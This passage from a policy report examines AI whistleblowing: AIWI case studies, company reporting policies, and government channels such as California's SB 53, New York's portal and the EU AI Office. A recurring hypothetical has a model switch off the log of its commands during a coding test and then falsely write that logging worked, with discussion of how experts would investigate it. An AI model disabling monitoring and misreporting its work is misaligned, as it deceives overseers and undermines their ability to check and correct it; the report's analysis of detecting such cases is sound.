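AIWI has also published case studies of six named whistleblowers and reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact". Four of the six had first complained inside their company. Lukasz Krupski raised safety problems at Tesla, then went to regulators and the press. AIWI links his case to a recall of two million vehicles. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still works there.

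The figure of 100 per cent is almost no guide to an insider's chances of having an impact. AIWI chose the cases from more than 70 known cases it found in a search, and cases usually become known because they had some effect. It also counts greater scrutiny by the public or regulators as impact, and almost every publicised case brings some scrutiny. If 200 other employees had reported problems internally without effect, none of them would appear in the collection and the figure would still be 100 per cent.

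The whistleblowers had the chance to comment on their own case studies, but the companies did not. The case studies are still useful to insiders who want to know what reporting can involve. AIWI acknowledges that it cannot tell how effective some of the companies' changes were. It credits only two of the six cases with significantly influencing new laws: that of Frances Haugen at Facebook, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo and the open letter on the right to warn.

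### What a published policy is worth

To judge whether an internal channel works, it helps to know how many reports it receives, how many prove justified, how long they take to resolve, and how many of the people who made them still work at the company a year later. No major AI developer publishes these figures. Anthropic once informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review of its RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's policy commits it to measuring compliance but not to publishing the results.

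Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Large AI developers in California should already have much of the information needed, since SB 53 requires them to share reports and responses with their directors every quarter. A company that receives only three reports a year could reasonably worry that publishing details would identify someone. It could combine figures from several years, or let an outside auditor see the figures and publish a conclusion.

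A policy without results is only a set of promises, which AIWI warns that employees usually cannot enforce unless a law or contract gives them that right. Most American technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason. A company that wants to silence people can also publish an excellent policy, and Transformer wondered how much of OpenAI's 2024 policy was public relations. AIWI accepts that publishing a policy does not guarantee protection.

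Publishing a reporting policy lets outsiders check it for gaps. For example, anyone can compare OpenAI's two policies and see that the ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters was removed, or that the deadlines do not apply to safety concerns. Outsiders cannot check xAI's unpublished policy for similar gaps. Publication also helps employees who are afraid to ask about the policy, because they can read it at home or show it to a lawyer without their manager knowing. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

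California's SB 53 gives developers a way to make their promises more credible. It requires a large developer's binding safety framework to describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows the framework. If OpenAI included its deadlines and a ban on identifying anonymous reporters, breaking either promise could lead to a fine. That risk also gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave such promises out.

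## Government channels for reports about AI

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI developer in San Francisco gives a model a routine coding test. The model switches off the log that records its commands, then writes in its summary that logging worked throughout. Her managers call it a software fault. She thinks the model deceived them, and she wants a government to investigate. Several governments would accept her report, but the office that receives it may be unable to judge it or act on it.

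### What an agency has to do with a tip

The agency must first receive the tip securely. If the researcher fills in a web form on her work laptop, her employer may see that she visited the agency's website, so the agency needs to warn her before she reaches the form. It also needs to limit which of its staff can open her files.

Next the agency has to establish whether it has legal authority over the subject. If it doesn't, it should send the report to an agency that does. OSHA failed to do this promptly with the warning about OceanGate's hull. But with every transfer, more people may learn the researcher's name, so the agency should ask her first unless the danger is urgent.

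Staff then have to sort the tips by how serious, urgent and credible they are. A vague warning about a model due for release tomorrow may deserve attention before a well-documented complaint about last year's paperwork.

An investigator can start verifying a tip without contacting the company, by comparing the researcher's account with documents the company has already filed or published. The investigator then needs the company's records, and a broad request hides the source better than a narrow one. The records may no longer exist. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to keep for five years any information it redacts from a published document,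 but this rule would not preserve a test result the company left out, because an omission is not a redaction. An early order to preserve all test logs would help, if the agency has the power to issue one.

The agency then has to act, by ordering a change, seeking a fine or passing its findings to someone who can. Finally, it should reply to the researcher so she does not conclude that reporting was pointless. It may have to keep details of the investigation secret, but it can usually tell her whether the case is still open and, if not, why it closed.

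### A hundred tips a day

The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, or roughly 100 every working day. Beri and Baker cite complaints that a team of only 30 to 50 people sifts them. If those people did nothing else, each would handle between 500 and 830 tips a year and could spend two to four hours on each. That is enough time to read a short letter and look up the company, but not to work through a technical file.

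The SEC gave awards to 47 people that year, about one for every 530 tips. Beri and Baker use the numbers of tips and awards to illustrate that whistleblower offices sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year. Many of the tips surely are unhelpful, but the ratio does not show how many. The SEC often pays an award years after receiving the tip, so when the number of tips is growing, the ratio understates the share that will eventually earn awards. An accurate tip also earns nothing if it leads to only a small fine or a private warning, or if the SEC already had the information.

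The ratio also depends on how many tips the agency can pursue. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 tips, of which 1,500 are accurate. Its investigators have time to pursue 300 of these, 60 cases end in sanctions, and 20 informants qualify for an award. The agency pays one informant for every 500 tips, although 15 per cent of the tips are accurate. If it hired twice as many investigators, it might pay twice as many awards even if the tips were no more accurate.

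A better test would have a second team reread a random sample of the tips the agency closed without action. If that team would have pursued many of them, the problem is the agency's sorting rather than the quality of the tips.

### Where an AI insider can report

The table compares the main channels open to AI insiders in December 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Protection of identity | Reply |
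|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Employees; for dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only risk staff | Breaches of law; catastrophic dangers | Confidentiality during the first review of a hotline call | No promise in SB 53 |
| New York attorney general | Any worker with inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal AI development | Anonymous portal | Two-way messages; no stated deadline |
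| EU AI Office | People who work for or with a developer | Breaches of the AI Act | Anonymous, encrypted tool | Updates through the tool |
| National authorities in the EU | Workers, contractors and others covered by the Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU rules | Legal duty of confidentiality | Legal deadlines |
| Listed regulators in Britain | Workers | Whatever each regulator oversees | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |
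| SEC | Anyone | Breaches of securities law | Anonymous tips, through a lawyer if the person wants an award | No promise of updates |

### California's two offices

Under SB 53, insiders' reports and companies' own incident reports go to different offices. The incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. A mid-2025 version of the bill would have sent them to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

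| | Insider's report | Company's incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Subject | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | A critical safety incident |
| Duty to report | None | Yes |
| Deadline | None | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What the state must do | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | Review the report |
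| Yearly anonymised summary | From January 2027, by the attorney general | From January 2027, by the Office of Emergency Services |

The Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to review incident reports from members of the public. In early 2026 it had not yet released its official reporting system and gave only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers.

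The researcher's case shows why the state needs both kinds of report. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Her coding test was not designed to elicit deception, so the company may have to report the behaviour. But the company first decides whether the risk has increased, and if it concludes that a software fault was the cause, it will file nothing. If the test had been designed to elicit deception, the company would have had no duty to report the behaviour as an incident. Either way, the state might learn of it only from an insider.

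An insider at an AI developer can use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which already served employees in every industry before the state passed its AI law, SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the state's channels carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. This is slightly too pessimistic about the hotline, because the attorney general and any agency that receives the call must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee describes no such duty after that review, when an investigator is most likely to contact the company.

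SB 53 also allows the attorney general to send an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list omits the risk to the employee, although the rule on yearly summaries protects her confidentiality. The attorney general could close this gap without new legislation by removing identifying details before forwarding a report.

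SB 53 requires a company to send updates to an employee who reports a concern internally, but it does not require the state to do the same for employees who report to it. The state's yearly summaries will show whether employees use its channel, though they may have to be vague. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. With so few companies, a summary that mentioned "one report of deception by a model" might reveal a lot about its source.

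### New York's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, says the appeal names no company and is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. James's office can already act on poor data security, fraud and hacking. From 1 January 2027 it can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

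The New York Attorney General's portal for these reports opened on 2 October 2019, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). Users need Tor, software that hides where they are connecting from, and receive a code that lets them return to their complaint and exchange messages with the office, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. When the portal opened, the office did not say whether it would report the number of complaints.

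A public appeal can still help when the reporting channel already exists, because many insiders do not know where to report. OSHA's press releases increased the number of complaints for about six months, so James may have to repeat her appeal. The appeal may also prompt companies to preserve evidence. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm warned AI companies that they may have to keep relevant documents once they can reasonably expect an investigation.

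On 17 November James announced ASSET, a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations across the attorney general's office. It seems to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI, but ten days later the office was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

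Much of New York's technical expertise will be outside ASSET. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office, DIGIT, that will oversee large developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems. If ASSET's lawyers want the centre's opinion on a tip, they will need a way to share the evidence without revealing who sent it. The act separately requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

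### Europe, Britain and Washington

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It opened its anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Since August 2026, the act has allowed the office to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers. It therefore comes closer than any American office to having both the expertise and the power that the researcher's report requires. The act covers models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based, so she could use the tool from San Francisco, though EU law might not protect her from retaliation there.

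The EU Whistleblower Directive sets deadlines for the authorities that member states choose to receive reports. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks it not to or doing so would put her identity at risk. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it must tell her what it has done or plans to do and why. If it lacks jurisdiction, it must pass the report securely to the right authority and tell her so. These duties do not bind the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a national authority. Authorities may respond sooner, but a three-month limit is far too long when a developer plans to release a dangerous model in ten days.

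Britain has no single office for reports about AI. A worker can go to whichever listed regulator covers the subject, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data or the Health and Safety Executive for dangers at work. Listed regulators must publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, but the Public Interest Disclosure Act sets no deadline for replying to whoever made a report. The government's AI Security Institute has experts who test frontier models, but it is not a regulator, so an employee in London with evidence like the researcher's would have no obvious place to take it.

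At the US federal level, where to report depends on which law someone may have broken. The SEC takes tips about companies that mislead investors, and the FBI takes reports of crimes. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, including those on AI chips, and Beri and Baker suggest that paid informants could help it find smugglers. None of these offices is responsible for handling cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Institute for Law & AI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 describes.

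### Judging a report of deception

To judge the researcher's report, someone has to find out why the log stopped. The model may have switched it off to avoid detection or to free disk space, or a script the model ran may have done so automatically. The false statement in the model's summary may have come from a standard template. An expert would repeat the test, changing one condition at a time, and check whether the model disabled the log more often when it had something to hide. The expert would need the original version of the model as well as the logs.

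Even deciding how many times to repeat a test takes expert judgement. Suppose the model disables the log in one run out of 50. An inspector may be reassured if the company shows him ten clean runs, but there is an 82 per cent chance of that result even if the researcher is right. He would need about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

An agency also needs expertise to sort tips before investigating them. In another hypothetical example, an agency receives 500 tips about AI in a year, and 20 of them describe a serious danger.

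| | Generalist staff | Specialist staff |
|---|---|---|
| Serious tips they recognise | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Other tips they select by mistake | 96 (20%) | 24 (5%) |
| Total investigations | 108 | 42 |
| Serious tips they miss | 8 | 2 |

If each investigation takes one person three weeks, the specialists save 198 weeks of work, about what four investigators do in a year. An agency that saves money by having generalists sort tips may spend more on investigations and miss more dangers.

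*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), includes how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Under SB 53, the report explains, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. Insiders' reports can help with that verification. If the attorney general received a researcher's tip about an event and the Office of Emergency Services had a company report calling the same event harmless, the contradiction would be a good reason to investigate that event first. If the company had filed no report, the state could ask whether it should have. The two offices would have to compare their files routinely to notice either problem.

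California can recruit people who understand these questions, but it has to compete with AI companies for them. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Even if experts confirm the deception, the state may have no power to act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If the developer followed its own framework, made no false statements and filed every required report, California could confirm that the researcher was right and still be unable to stop the release.

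Governor Gavin Newsom once said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that would let the state set safety standards, require independent testing, expand incident reporting and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he has also ordered agencies to speed up two new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. The attorney general might use these verifiers and auditors to assess tips, provided they do not also work for the company being reported.

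### A dedicated office or existing agencies

Beri and Baker propose a central whistleblower office for the whole AI industry, which would receive and investigate tips. It would pay rewards, take anonymous tips and advise uncertain insiders. It would also advertise through press releases and compulsory training, and ask officials and industry leaders to endorse it publicly. It would have better funding and more staff than earlier programmes. The proposal includes witness protection for informants threatened with violence. Foreign informants, such as someone at a chip factory in Taiwan, could receive S visas, which the United States gives to people who help with investigations.

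The main advantage of a dedicated office is that the same experts would see every tip. Two agencies that each received a report of a model disabling logs at a different company might treat both as minor faults, while a single team could notice the pattern. Insiders would also have only one address to remember. Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, similarly argues that state attorneys general should have separate AI hotlines, because adding AI to an existing complaints form would collect less precise information. His proposal is for consumers, but a form written for securities fraud would be just as poorly suited to the researcher's report.

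Existing agencies already have legal powers, investigators and, in New York, a working anonymous portal. A new office would need legislation, and if it had no AI law to enforce, it could only pass its findings to another agency. It would have to refer many tips in any case, because other agencies would still handle fraud, data breaches and smuggling. It might also receive too few tips to keep its experts busy. Psst received roughly 100 requests in its first year, about as many as the SEC receives in a day. Relying on a single office would also leave insiders more exposed if its leaders lost interest, whereas a researcher ignored by officials in California can still write to those in New York.

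The 30 case studies do not settle whether reports about AI should go to a dedicated office or an existing agency. Beri and Baker studied how to attract tips and deliberately left out how to process them, and none of their whistleblowers could report to a dedicated AI office. Their findings support rewards, protection and good publicity, all of which an existing agency could offer.

For now, a specialist team inside an agency that can already investigate and sue looks like a better choice than a separate office, at least in the United States. New York went from a public appeal to an announced unit in two months, though it has not yet shown that it can hire engineers as well as attorneys. The team's experts could review companies' incident reports when there were few tips to assess. The case for a separate office would become much stronger if Congress created a federal AI regulator, because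 the office could then be part of that regulator and use its powers.
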